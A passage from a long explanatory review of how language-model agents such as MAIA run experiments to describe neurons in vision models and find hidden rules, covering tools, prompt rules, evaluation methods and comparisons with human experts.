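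Suppose a player in a guessing game has to find the rule "animals" and guesses "vertebrates" from the first examples. A dog, a frog and a trout will all fit the rule, as will any other vertebrate, so testing them can't show that the guess is too narrow. To discover that, the player has to propose something they expect to fail, such as an ant. A guess that is too broad can be caught by testing something it includes. When GPT-4 suspected that the road-transport function covered transport in general, testing a boat was enough to show that this hypothesis was too broad. To find out whether the function also covered highways, GPT-4 would have had to test a word outside the hypothesis.

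OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat did best of the 12 models, naming the category in 75% of 100 games. The best model that did not reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-V3.1, managed 41%. Models that more often proposed words they expected to fit tended to succeed less often (rank correlation −0.78). Such words made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's proposals and between 66% and 82% of proposals from the models that answered without long reasoning. The correlation is partly due to the design of the games, which reward testing words from outside the hypothesis. In 92% of the games GPT-5.2-Chat failed, it had at some point guessed a rule about spelling, such as the number of vowels, instead of one about meaning.

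Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Failing to Falsify* that simple advice helps in a similar game with numbers. Models start with three whole numbers that fit a hidden rule and have 45 turns to discover it. Success ranged from 6% for a small Qwen3 model to 73% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then tried two instructions borrowed from experiments with people. One was to pick a property of the last example and try its opposite, and the other was to look for two rules at once, the hidden rule and its complement. Average success rose from 42% to 56% among the six models that reasoned before answering, but looking for two rules made some of the models that didn't reason first worse. The test set had only 16 rules. Reasoning also improved the Qwen3 models without making them more likely to seek counterexamples, so failing to seek them is only part of the difficulty.

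An agent's experiments are adaptive only if the results affect what it tries next. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*. Their benchmark has 96 hidden systems, including ciphers, logic circuits and moving objects, and a model has to predict each system's outputs for new inputs after 10 or 20 queries. OpenAI's o3, the best of 19 models, averaged over 70% on most of the easy systems and about 40% on most of the hard ones. With three other strong models of the time, the researchers withheld all the outputs until the last query. On the circuits and ciphers, these models did about as well as when they saw each output immediately, so a fixed list of queries would have served them about as well. In one published example, o4-mini explored a circuit with eight inputs by switching them on one at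 a time, in order, even when it could see the results.

Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, take part of the decision away from the model. Their hidden functions are 1,114 short Python programs. The language model writes many candidate programs that fit the examples so far, and an algorithm looks for the input on which the candidates disagree most. If p(y) is the weighted share of candidates that predict output y for a given input, the expected information from testing that input is

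−Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

The value is zero when all candidate programs predict the same output, and one bit when they split evenly between two outputs. After each test, the algorithm discards the candidates that predicted the wrong output, and it stops when more than half of the remaining weight falls on candidates that behave alike.

This procedure was more accurate than agents that chose their own inputs for five of six small open models, by up to 22 percentage points, and less accurate for the sixth. Choosing inputs at random within the same procedure gave about the same accuracy but took more rounds. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from considering many hypotheses at once, whereas an agent usually pursues one. The procedure can still settle on a wrong program, because the models give far too much weight to their highest-ranked candidates.

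An agent that writes its hypotheses as code can also check them by running them on everything it has already observed. GPT-4 would have found its mistake about the drop near x = 6 if it had run its code on the 101 whole numbers it had just tested. The agent in *Schema* (2026) routinely makes this check while exploring games with unknown rules, and it solved all 21 public games in a benchmark called DiG-bench. In the text games of *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), however, the top human players still beat the best agent, and agents sometimes learned a rule but failed to build a strategy on it.

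*ChiProgramBench* (Gou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the hardest of these tests and uses the most recent models. An agent has six hours to build a replacement that behaves identically to a simulated electronic circuit. It can send signals into the circuit and read what comes out, but the connections have no meaningful names and it isn't told what the circuit is for. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra figured out a circuit that computes Fourier transforms, which split a signal into its frequencies. It noticed that a constant input gave one nonzero result in every 1,024 samples, identified an unusual rounding rule from further tests, and built a replacement that passed all 101 hidden test cases. GPT-6-Astra typically used 61 commands to query each unlabelled circuit, compared with GPT-4's four or so exchanges with a FIND function.

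On unlabelled circuits, GPT-6-Astra produced replacements that passed every hidden test in 12 of 36 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 14 of 36. The four other models never succeeded. These circuits are much harder than anything in FIND because they have internal memory and precise timing, so a model that failed on them might still detect a corrupted interval or a gap in a list of capitals.

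Across all the models, 16 replacements scored above 99% but still failed at least one test, because long stretches of ordinary behaviour dominate the score, as the flat stretches did for GPT-4's code. All four of GPT-6-Astra's attempts at a network circuit were among these near misses. In one, the agent ran 26 checks of its own and found no mismatch. Gou and colleagues observe that agents confirm how a circuit behaves in ordinary use but rarely construct the unusual cases, such as an interrupted exchange of signals, in which rival explanations predict different outputs. The number of commands an agent used to query a circuit had almost no correlation with its score.

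## How does MAIA carry out an experiment on a vision neuron?

Rott Shaham and colleagues built MAIA with GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images as well as text. MAIA can therefore study neurons that take images, which the FIND agent could not do because it worked entirely in text. It has tools to look at the photographs that activate a neuron most, generate a new picture, change one object in it and see whether the activation changes.

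MAIA carries out experiments by writing Python programs. The FIND agent needed only a single command, but an experiment on a vision neuron usually takes several steps, such as generating six pictures, measuring the neuron's activation on each, describing the active regions and saving the results. GPT-4V writes one program for the whole sequence. The surrounding software runs it and returns the results, which GPT-4V reads before writing the next program.

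Before the first experiment, GPT-4V receives two texts. The first documents the functions it can use and includes short code examples. The second, the user prompt, sets the task, which here is to describe the visual concepts that activate one neuron most strongly. Researchers can use the same tools for other tasks by rewriting the user prompt, as the MIT group did to look for faults in an image classifier.

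### The neuron and the tools

The functions fall into two groups, System and Tools. System represents the neuron under study. A program selects the neuron by model, layer and unit number, for example unit 122 in layer 4 of the image classifier ResNet-152. The program can then submit any list of images. For each image, it gets back the activation and a copy of the image with everything outside the most active region darkened. According to the documentation, the activation is the neuron's maximum on that image rather than its average, so a small bow tie can produce as high a value as a large one.

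The masked copy is useful because a high activation for a picture of a man in a suit could be due to his tie, collar or chin. But the mask shows where the neuron is active, so it may leave out things the activation depends on. For the neuron that responds to grass near animals, the mask would highlight the grass, although the neuron would not be active there without the animals.

Tools contains six functions:

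| Function | What the program supplies | What it gets back |
|---|---|---|
| `dataset_exemplars` | the neuron | the 15 photographs that activate it most, masked, with their activations |
| `text2image` | text prompts | a new picture for each prompt |
| `edit_images` | text prompts and editing instructions | pairs of pictures, before and after the edit |
| `describe_images` | masked pictures and their titles | a description of the highlighted region in each picture |
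| `summarize_images` | a set of masked pictures | a description of what the highlighted regions have in common |
| `log_experiment` | activations, pictures and notes | nothing, but the results stay available in later rounds |

The exemplars come from the validation set of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. GPT-4V may use the tools in any order, and it often starts with this one. The exemplars give it a set of inputs certain to activate the neuron, which the FIND agent lacked. The documentation overstates what they show when it describes them as the neuron's typical behaviour on real images. They are the top 0.03% of the validation set's 50,000 photographs, so a concept that activates the neuron only moderately may not appear among them.

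Two other pretrained models make the test pictures. Stable Diffusion generates an image from a text prompt, and InstructPix2Pix edits an image according to a written instruction. The documented version of `edit_images` takes a prompt instead of an existing image, generates a picture from it, and then edits that picture, so MAIA cannot use the tool to change one of the exemplars. It has to prompt for a picture that resembles them and check that the unedited version activates the neuron too.

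GPT-4V chooses what to record in the log, and any results it leaves out are unavailable in later experiments. It also has to fit each experiment into a single function. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes SAIA, a later agent based on MAIA's tools, which relaxes these restrictions. SAIA can write several blocks of code per experiment, reuse variables from earlier experiments, and display text and images in whatever format it chooses.

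### One run, from exemplars to label

*MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, a news article from the researchers' laboratory, MIT CSAIL, describes MAIA's work on one neuron. MAIA began with the exemplars, which showed people in formal clothes and close-ups of their chins and necks. It proposed that the neuron might respond to facial expressions, chins or neckties. The exemplars could not distinguish these hypotheses, because a photograph of a man in a tie usually shows his chin and expression too. MAIA then generated and edited pictures to test each hypothesis separately. In one experiment, it added a bow tie to a picture of a human face, and the neuron's activation rose.

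The program below is an illustration of how MAIA could test all three hypotheses at once, and does not come from the published run:

```python
def run_experiment(system, tools):
    portraits = ["a clean-shaven man with an open collar"] * 3
    edits = ["replace the open collar with a bow tie",
             "make the man laugh",
             "cover the man's chin with a thick beard"]
    pictures, titles = tools.edit_images(portraits, edits)
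    activations, masked = system.neuron(pictures)
    notes = tools.describe_images(masked, titles)
    tools.log_experiment(activations, masked, titles, notes)
```

The program produces six pictures, with each original followed by its edited version. If the neuron responds to neckties and similar items, the first edit should raise the activation and the other two should make little difference. If it responds to facial expressions, the laugh should change the activation. The originals all show a bare chin, so if the neuron responds to chins, it should already activate strongly on them, and the beard should lower the activation.

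A higher activation after the first edit would support the necktie hypothesis but would not show how general the concept is. The neuron might respond only to bow ties, to anything worn around the neck, or to formal clothing of any kind. MAIA would therefore revise its list and test these possibilities in the next round, for example with a scarf, a long tie and a dinner jacket worn without a tie. One published experiment by Rott Shaham and colleagues shows bow ties on a pet and on a child, which tests whether the neuron responds to the bow tie itself or only to one worn by a man in a suit. The published excerpts are short, and MAIA often runs many more experiments before reaching a conclusion.

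When GPT-4V decides it has finished, it writes a description and a shorter label. The researchers ask for a description that is specific and complete, such as "dogs running on the grass" instead of "dog". Their examples of good labels include "wheels on cars" and "text displayed on computer screens". If the neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, the description should join them with "OR", and each concept should get its own label.

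### Editing a picture as a causal test

An edit can show whether a feature causes a high activation or merely accompanies it. If x is the original picture, x′ the edited one and a the activation, the effect of the edit is

a(x′) − a(x).

If the two pictures differ only in the bow tie, the bow tie is responsible for the difference in the neuron's activation. Comparing exemplars does not allow this conclusion, because photographs of different people differ in many ways. Even a very large collection is unlikely to include the same man in the same pose and light with and without his tie.

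Editing also lets MAIA test combinations that almost never appear in photographs. In one published example, MAIA added antelope horns to a horse. If all of a neuron's exemplars were antelopes, an edit like this would test whether the horns alone are enough to activate it. However, a network trained on ordinary photographs may respond oddly to such strange pictures. When Rott Shaham and colleagues used MAIA to study a dog-breed classifier, they told MAIA not to generate pictures very unlike those in the training data.

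MAIA can answer only a narrow question with each edit, so it may need several. For instance, if replacing the cow in a meadow with a rock lowers the neuron's activation, the activation may also depend on the grass, and MAIA has to replace the grass with sand to find out.

The editing model often fails to remove objects, so the researchers tell GPT-4V to write "replace the bowtie with a plain shirt" instead of "remove the bowtie". The experiment then compares a bow tie with a shirt rather than with no bow tie. This is usually harmless, but it can be misleading if a neuron is polysemantic and responds to, say, both dogs and cats. If MAIA replaces a dog with a cat, the activation stays high, and MAIA might wrongly conclude that the dog did not cause the activation. Replacing the dog with a lamp would correct the mistake.

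All of this assumes that the editing model changes what it was told to change and nothing else, and it sometimes fails to.

### Descriptions from a fresh instance

GPT-4V's own hypotheses are in the conversation when it looks at the results, so it could see what it expects to see, such as a bow tie in an unclear picture. To limit this confirmation bias, Rott Shaham and colleagues had `describe_images` and `summarize_images` call a new instance of GPT-4V without access to the earlier experiments. The new instance describes what is in the highlighted regions. If it describes white collars where MAIA expected bow ties, MAIA has a reason to reconsider its hypothesis. The description can also show that the image generator did not follow the prompt.

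The researchers noticed that MAIA used the summary function when earlier hypotheses had failed or when the images combined several things in a complicated way. That is sensible, but confirmation bias is most dangerous when a hypothesis seems to be succeeding, and in those cases MAIA may not use the function to get a second description.

The fresh instance also affects only one step of the experiment. The original instance still decides which pictures to make and what the results mean. If it tests only pictures of men in ties, accurate descriptions will not make up for the missing tests. Because both instances are the same model, they may also misread a picture in the same way.

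### Rules in the prompt

The researchers also tell GPT-4V in the user prompt how to reason between experiments. After each result, it should summarize what the activating images have in common, without being influenced by its earlier hypotheses. It should then list several hypotheses, including general and specific versions of the same concept and combinations of unrelated concepts. The next experiment should test every hypothesis on the list.

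This last rule addresses a common weakness of agents, pursuing only one idea at a time. In the run described by MIT CSAIL, it required MAIA to test chins and facial expressions as well as neckties. But the rule cannot help with a hypothesis that MAIA never lists. If every hypothesis concerns something worn around the neck, testing them all will not reveal that the neuron also responds to the bows on wrapped presents.

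GPT-4V must continue until it has proved or disproved all of its hypotheses, and it should confirm the final one in more than one experiment. One clear result can disprove a hypothesis such as "any necktie activates this neuron", but no number of pictures can prove it, because the next picture might be an exception. In practice, MAIA stops when GPT-4V is confident enough. The prompt sets no minimum number of pictures and no limit on rounds. Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that a behaviour may be present even if MAIA finds no evidence of it.

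*AnyBottle* (2026), a more recent project that uses a version of MAIA to label visual concepts, has a firmer stopping rule: the agent is told to conclude after 25 rounds. Its prompt is also shorter, because it was written for smaller models that run locally, and recommends only one to three new pictures or edits per program.

The most questionable rule in MAIA's prompt is that GPT-4V should update its hypotheses only if the new activations are higher than those in previous experiments. This suits the stated task of finding what activates the neuron most. It also discourages GPT-4V from giving up a good hypothesis because of a weak response to a badly generated picture. The log also favors high activations. Once MAIA has retrieved the exemplars, the log can use their activations to set a threshold, and it adds an instruction to keep experimenting if later results fall below it.

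The rule favours the strongest response, so MAIA can miss a weaker second concept. For example, a neuron might have an activation of about 10 for dogs, 6 for cars and nearly 0 for everything else. Its 15 exemplars may well all show dogs. If MAIA then tests a picture of a car and gets 6, that is strong evidence of a second concept, because unrelated pictures score close to 0. But under the rule, MAIA should not revise its hypothesis, because 6 is lower than 10. Elsewhere in the prompt, the researchers ask for every concept the neuron responds to, so GPT-4V has to reconcile the two instructions.

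Taken literally, the rule also prevents MAIA from revising a hypothesis when a prediction fails. If MAIA is testing whether a neuron responds to dogs, a low activation for a dog on sand should lead it to revise that hypothesis. GPT-4 made this kind of revision in the FIND run on road transport, where it narrowed its hypothesis after "boat" scored low. MAIA's rule would have blocked that revision, because no later word scored higher than "car" had in the first round.

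Under a better rule, the agent would revise its hypothesis whenever a result clearly differs from the prediction, whether the activation is higher or lower. GPT-4V may already behave more like this, since the researchers also tell it to draw conclusions from the data and to disprove hypotheses. Their published comparisons vary MAIA's tools but not its revision rule, so they do not show how much the rule affected the descriptions.

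### Inputs without internals

MAIA changes pictures and reads activations. It has no tool for overwriting an activation, deleting a neuron or altering the network's weights. The System class holds the loaded network, but its documented functions only load the model and measure the neuron.

Editing an image therefore tests how the picture affects the neuron, but not how the neuron affects the network's final answer. Even if bow ties activate a neuron, the network might recognize them just as well without it.

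Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes, criticize both MAIA and OpenAI's earlier method on these grounds. They argue that an explanation should be judged by interventions on the network as well as by how well it predicts activations. OpenAI's researchers had described such a test for language models. It replaces a neuron's real activations with the ones predicted from its explanation and measures how much the model's output changes. The score is

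1 − D(predicted) / D(mean),

where D(predicted) is the average change in the output when the predicted activations replace the real ones, and D(mean) is the change when the neuron's average activation replaces them. A score of 1 means that the substitution leaves the output unchanged. A score of 0 means that the explanation is no more useful than the average. The test is expensive to run, so OpenAI relied mostly on its correlation score.

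This test would be hard to apply to MAIA's descriptions because it requires a predicted activation for every input. Rott Shaham and colleagues note that the descriptions cover only the concepts that strongly activate a neuron, which is not enough information to predict its full range of activations. Deleting the neuron is simpler and requires no such prediction. If MAIA describes a neuron as responding to bow ties, a researcher could set its activation to zero and check whether the classifier becomes worse at recognizing them.

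## How accurate were MAIA's descriptions?

A good description of a neuron lets someone predict which new pictures will activate it. Rott Shaham and colleagues made this their main test of MAIA because nobody knows the correct descriptions of real neurons. They also built artificial neurons with known descriptions and compared MAIA with human experts who had the same tools. They concluded that MAIA described neurons better than MILAN did and, in many cases, about as well as the experts. MAIA beat MILAN on every test and matched the experts on the artificial neurons, but the experts did better on most of the tests with real ones.

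The real neurons came from three vision models: ResNet-152, an image classifier trained on labelled photographs; DINO, a vision transformer trained on images without labels; and the image half of CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with texts. The researchers chose 100 neurons at random from each model, spread over early and late layers.

MAIA and the original MILAN captioner described all of these neurons. The experts received MAIA's instructions and wrote their own programs with its tools, but described only a random quarter of the neurons, about 25 per model. A February 2025 version of the paper added scores for CLIP-Dissect, which picks a word for each neuron based on its activations on a fixed set of images.

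### Testing a label on new pictures

The researchers call their test a predictive evaluation. For each neuron, it has four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads each method's label and writes seven prompts for pictures that should activate the neuron strongly, plus seven for neutral pictures that have nothing to do with the label. For the label "intricate masks", the first seven might include a Venetian mask and a tribal mask, and the neutral ones a red bus and a field of flowers.
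2. The researchers pool the prompts from MAIA, MILAN and the experts, which makes 42. (For a neuron that no expert described, two methods would supply only 28.)
3. Another instance of GPT-4 reads one label at a time. It picks the seven prompts in the pool that fit the label best and the seven that fit it least.
4. The image generator DALL-E 3 draws the chosen prompts, and the researchers measure the neuron's activation on each picture.

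Each label therefore gets two scores. If a(x) is the activation for picture x, the positive score is

(a(x₁) + … + a(x₇)) / 7

over the seven pictures that should activate the neuron, and the neutral score is the same average over the seven that should not. An accurate label has a high positive score and a low neutral one.

Pooling the prompts makes it harder for an incomplete label to score well. Rott Shaham and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to trains or dogs and a method that labels it "trains". If GPT-4 tested that label only on the prompts written for it, the positive pictures would all show trains and the neutral ones would show buses and flowers, so the label would look perfect. But if another method's label includes dogs, the pool also contains prompts for pictures of dogs. Dogs are unrelated to trains, so GPT-4 may choose some of these prompts as neutral, and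 the neuron will then respond strongly to pictures that should leave it inactive if the label were complete.

Some invented numbers show how large the penalty might be. Suppose the neuron's activation is 10 for any train or dog and 0 for everything else. MILAN's label is "trains", while MAIA and the experts both write "trains or dogs", and GPT-4 turns each of their labels into four prompts about trains and three about dogs. The pool then has 15 train prompts, 6 dog prompts and 21 neutral ones. If GPT-4 picks MILAN's seven neutral prompts at random from the 27 that don't mention trains, it will pick between one and two dogs on average:

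| Label | Prompts available | Positive score | Neutral score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trains" | its own 14 | 10 | 0 |
| "trains" | all 42 | 10 | about 2.2 |
| "trains or dogs" | all 42 | 10 | 0 |

The incomplete label lowers only the neutral score. Its positive pictures still get the full score, because there are plenty of trains to choose from. A high positive score is therefore good evidence that a label names something the neuron responds to, but poor evidence that it names everything. This matters for the comparison between MAIA and the other methods, which relies mainly on positive scores.

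Pooling also cannot reveal a concept that every method has missed. If no description mentions dogs, the pool will probably contain no pictures of dogs, and "trains" will again look perfect. The researchers acknowledge that the test is informative only if the methods produce relevant prompts, and that it mainly serves to compare methods. The test is still stricter than FIND's unit tests, because some of the wrong choices come from rival descriptions of the same neuron rather than from unrelated functions.

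GPT-4 may introduce its own bias, since it writes the prompts and matches them to labels, and MAIA's labels come from GPT-4V, a version of the same model. It may do both tasks better with MAIA's wording than with MILAN's short phrases or a person's notes.

### Scores on real neurons

These are the average positive scores for each model:

| Model | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | MAIA | Human experts (a quarter of the neurons) |
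|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.37 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| DINO | 1.03 | 0.44 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| CLIP | 2.79 | 3.36 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

MAIA scored higher than MILAN on all three models. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because activations have no natural unit and some neurons return much larger numbers than others. The average therefore depends mostly on neurons with large activations. For example, if a better label doubles one neuron's score from 0.5 to 1, and a slightly worse label lowers another's from 10 to 9, the average falls. MAIA still scored higher than MILAN when Rott Shaham and colleagues normalized each neuron's scores by its activation percentiles.

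On DINO, MAIA's average score is almost twice MILAN's, but most of that lead comes from one layer, MLP 9. MAIA may have understood the neurons in that layer much better than MILAN did, though the average does not show that its advantage was this large throughout the model.

CLIP-Dissect runs no experiments, but it came close to MAIA on the other two models. Its positive score was 0.13 lower on ResNet-152 and 0.05 lower on CLIP. It was slightly ahead on the gap between positive and neutral scores, with 2.23 to MAIA's 2.17 on ResNet-152 and 1.81 to MAIA's 1.66 on CLIP. These differences are too small to show that either method is better. On DINO, however, CLIP-Dissect did worse than MILAN, so it is not a dependable substitute for MAIA.

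MAIA's lead over MILAN doesn't by itself show that running experiments improves descriptions, because the two methods also use different models to describe the images. GPT-4V is far more capable than MILAN's captioner and might write better labels from the same 15 exemplars. To test the effect of experiments, the researchers gave GPT-4V only the exemplars in a separate study of MAIA's tools.

The comparison with the experts is less certain still. The experts' averages are based on about 25 neurons per model, a quarter as many as MAIA's, so one or two neurons with very large activations could change the result. The experts scored clearly higher than MAIA on ResNet-152 and slightly lower on CLIP. On DINO, their published average of 1.97 would put them about level with MAIA, but it does not match their scores for the separate layers. Weighting those scores by the number of neurons in each layer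 gives about 2.75, which would put the experts well ahead.

### Artificial neurons with known descriptions

Predictive evaluation ranks labels without showing whether the best one is correct. So the researchers built 85 synthetic neurons, which are programs that respond to a concept chosen in advance. FIND used the same idea with words and numbers instead of pictures.

Each synthetic neuron combines two existing vision models. Grounded DINO, an object detector separate from the DINO model above, takes a picture and a text such as "stripes" and draws boxes around whatever matches the text. SAM then traces the outline of the object inside each box. The synthetic neuron returns the picture with everything outside the outline darkened, and its activation is the detector's confidence that the concept is present. If no match is good enough, the neuron stays inactive. MAIA can therefore study a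 synthetic neuron with the same tools it uses on a real one. The exemplars are the 15 pictures with the highest activations in CC3M, a collection of captioned web images.

There are three kinds of synthetic neuron:

| Kind | When it activates | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Single concept | the concept is present | stripes; tail; pizza |
| A OR B | at least one of two concepts is present | truck OR train; stairs OR fruit |
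| A only if B | A is present, and so is B | dog, if there is a leash; grass, if there is a dog |

About half of the synthetic neurons respond to a single concept. The "A OR B" neurons imitate polysemantic ones. The conditional neurons resemble the real neuron that responds to grass only near animals, and they are a particularly good test of how well an agent experiments. All the exemplars of the "dog, if there is a leash" neuron should show a dog on a leash, but the program highlights only the dog, so an interpreter that looks only at the highlighted regions would probably write "dogs". To find the condition, an agent has to notice the leashes and then test a dog without one.

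When both concepts are present, an "A OR B" neuron's activation is the average of the detector's two confidence scores. If the detector gives a train 0.8 and a truck 0.4, the activation is 0.8 for the train alone but 0.6 for the two together. An agent that adds a truck to a picture of a train could see the activation fall and wrongly conclude that trucks have nothing to do with the neuron, unless it also tests a truck by itself.

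Rott Shaham and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge the descriptions. In each trial, a worker saw the correct label and two descriptions, and chose the one that better matched the label. For a neuron that responds to tails, the choice might be between "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals". Ten workers judged each pair. Workers preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73% of trials, the experts' to MILAN's in 83%, and MAIA's to the experts' in 53%.

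MAIA's win over MILAN is convincing. MILAN may even have had an advantage, because the concepts for the synthetic neurons came from the same collection of human annotations it was trained on.

MAIA's 53% against the experts is close to the 50% expected if the two were equally good. The experts described a quarter of the synthetic neurons, or about 21, so ten judges per neuron would make about 210 trials. If those trials were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 7 percentage points either way. The true margin is probably wider, because the ten judges of each pair saw the same two descriptions. The paper reports a margin of only 0.1 points, which is far too small for a study of this size. The result is consistent with MAIA being as good as the experts, or somewhat better or worse.

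The preferences also don't show how many of MAIA's descriptions were correct. A judge has to choose one of the two, so a poor description can win against a worse one. The published rates also combine all three kinds of neuron, so they would not reveal whether MAIA did very well on pizza and stripes but missed most of the leashes. The researchers also ran the predictive evaluation on the synthetic neurons, and MAIA again beat MILAN and was about level with the experts.

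Synthetic neurons can represent only what the detector can find. The researchers checked by hand that it found every concept on their list consistently, which restricted them to simple things with familiar names. They say they could not imitate real neurons that respond to low-level features such as edges, or those that respond to a visual similarity between different things, such as the pattern of spokes around a centre that flower petals share with bicycle wheels. Both kinds are harder to describe than a neuron that responds to pizza, so MAIA's results on the synthetic neurons probably overstate how well it would do on a typical real one.

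Synthetic neurons are simpler than real ones in other ways too. Each responds to at most two concepts, while some real neurons respond to more. The detector's threshold removes weak responses, which can mislead an agent studying a real neuron or help it recognize that it is close to the right description.

### What the exemplars and generated pictures added

To find out which tools mattered, Rott Shaham and colleagues tested three altered versions of MAIA on the neurons the experts had described. One could not generate images, another had no exemplars, and the third used DALL-E 3 instead of MAIA's usual image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5. They report that both versions missing one tool did worse on average than the full system, while the version with DALL-E 3 did better.

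The detailed scores, with the positive score first and the neutral score second, are:

| Model | Exemplars only | Stable Diffusion | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 3.53 / 1.54 | 3.56 / 1.33 | 4.64 / 1.53 |
| DINO | 1.48 / −0.37 | 1.98 / −0.23 | 1.88 / −0.27 |
| CLIP | 2.34 / 1.90 | 3.62 / 1.75 | 4.34 / 1.90 |

The paper labels these columns only by the source of the pictures (ImageNet, SD-v1.5 and DALL-E 3), so it is unclear whether the middle column is for the full system or the version without exemplars. Either way, comparing it with the first column shows how much better GPT-4V did when it could test pictures of its own.

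The benefit of the experiments varied greatly between models. On CLIP, the gap between positive and neutral scores rose from 0.44 to 1.87. With exemplars alone, GPT-4V's labels for CLIP neurons had barely separated pictures that should activate the neuron from pictures that should not. The gap rose less on DINO, from 1.85 to 2.21, and on ResNet-152, from 1.99 to 2.23. The ResNet-152 increase came almost entirely from a lower neutral score, which could mean that the experiments uncovered concepts the exemplars had not shown, though a change of 0.2 on about 25 neurons could also be chance.

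This is better evidence that experiments help than the comparison with MILAN, because GPT-4V wrote the labels both with and without experiments. But it shows only that they help GPT-4V, and other methods may get more out of a fixed set of pictures. CLIP-Dissect's gap on CLIP was 1.81, close to what GPT-4V reached with generated pictures, although that figure covers all 100 neurons and GPT-4V's covers a quarter of them. CLIP-Dissect uses a neuron's activations on a whole collection of images, so it can also use the ones that leave the neuron inactive, whereas GPT-4V without experiments saw only the 15 that activated the neuron most.

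Rott Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA did best when it began with the exemplars and then tested generated pictures. In the conference version of the paper, they suggest that MAIA could use a method like MILAN as a tool to get a first guess, which it would then test.

Replacing Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DALL-E 3 raised the positive score by 1.08 on ResNet-152 and 0.72 on CLIP, and made little difference on DINO. The researchers think this means MAIA is limited more by its tools than by its ability to use them. Stable Diffusion 1.5 sometimes adds things to a picture or leaves out part of the prompt, so GPT-4V may draw conclusions from a picture that doesn't match what it asked for. A generator that follows prompts more closely gives it more reliable results.

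Another possible explanation for part of the improvement is that DALL-E 3 also draws the pictures for the predictive evaluation, so this version of MAIA experimented on the same kind of picture that the researchers later used to score it. If DALL-E 3 tends to draw bow ties in a certain style, MAIA could learn which wording produces bow ties that activate a neuron strongly. That would raise the score without making the description better at predicting how the neuron responds to photographs. The researchers could separate the two explanations by scoring both versions on real photographs or on pictures from a third generator.

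MAIA's accuracy also depends on its backbone model. Rott Shaham and colleagues tried replacing GPT-4V with freely available vision-language models, which did significantly worse, though early experiments suggested that extra training might help. All the scores for the full system come from the preview version of GPT-4V that OpenAI released in late 2023. *SAIA*, the later agent built on MAIA's tools, can use newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and agents with current models would probably score differently.

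### Were the descriptions as good as an expert's?

In another experiment, the researchers measured how much the descriptions helped people. Participants read a description of a neuron and picked the images they thought would activate it. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Model | MILAN's descriptions | MAIA's descriptions | Experts' descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 66.0% | 78.5% | 85.5% |
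| DINO | 48.0% | 67.4% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 57.2% | 65.2% | 69.6% |

On every model, people made more accurate predictions with MAIA's descriptions than with MILAN's, and the most accurate with the experts'. MAIA's descriptions closed between 58% and 65% of the accuracy gap between MILAN's and the experts'. The remaining gap was smallest on CLIP, at 4.4 percentage points, and largest on DINO, where people were wrong about a third of the time with MAIA's descriptions and less than a fifth of the time with the experts'.

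These results are easier to interpret than average activations because a neuron with very large activations cannot dominate a percentage of correct choices, and people predict directly from the descriptions, without a language model in between. The results also help with the experts' doubtful DINO average. The printed value of 1.97 suggests that the experts tied with MAIA, but their scores for the separate layers suggest that they did clearly better. The 14-point difference in people's predictions is much more consistent with a clear lead.

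On CLIP, MAIA's labels had a slightly higher positive score than the experts' in the predictive evaluation, but people predicted activations better from the experts' descriptions. The difference in positive scores may be noise. GPT-4 may also have interpreted MAIA's wording more accurately than people did.

The abstract of the published paper calls MAIA's descriptions "comparable to those generated by expert human experimenters". That is fair for synthetic neurons, as far as 21 neurons can show, but too generous for real ones. The experts had the better positive score on ResNet-152 and probably on DINO, and their descriptions were more useful to people on all three models. The project's web page says more cautiously that MAIA's labels are comparable to the experts' "in many cases". This is easier to defend, because MAIA could have matched or beaten the experts on many individual neurons despite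 these averages.

The best evidence that MAIA can match human experts comes from the version with DALL-E 3. On the quarter of the neurons that the experts also described, it scored 4.64 to their 4.15 on ResNet-152 and 4.34 to their 3.29 on CLIP. But this version ran its experiments with the same image generator that the test used. If the experts worked with MAIA's standard tools, they had a weaker generator and might have improved with DALL-E 3 too.

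The experts also used MAIA's method, submitting pictures and reading activations. Researchers who study a neuron closely can examine the network's internals too, as *Zoom In* did, so even a clear tie with the experts would not show how MAIA's descriptions compare with the results of that kind of investigation.

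## Do experiments give better descriptions than a fixed set of examples?

GPT-4V labelled neurons better when it could test its own pictures than when it saw only the exemplars, but this does not show that an agent beats the best methods that run no experiments. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared MAIA with four other methods, independently of MAIA's developers. People assessed each method's labels for 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers. MAIA had no advantage over the simpler methods, and on one classifier it came last.

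The researchers, at the University of California San Diego, have some stake in the result because members of their group had developed three of the other four methods. One of those three scored about as low as MAIA.

### Scoring a label on the whole range of activations

Most earlier studies showed people the images that activated a neuron most and asked whether the description fitted them. A label can pass this test even if it is too narrow, too broad or incomplete. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 for dogs, 6 for cars and 0 for everything else, dogs and cars each appear in 5% of a collection, and all 15 exemplars happen to show golden retrievers. With these invented numbers, four labels compare as follows:

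| Label | Share of the collection it covers | Fits every exemplar? | Correlation with activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| golden retrievers | 1% | yes | 0.37 |
| animals | 20% | yes | 0.34 |
| dogs | 5% | yes | 0.85 |
| dogs or cars | 10% | yes | 0.97 |

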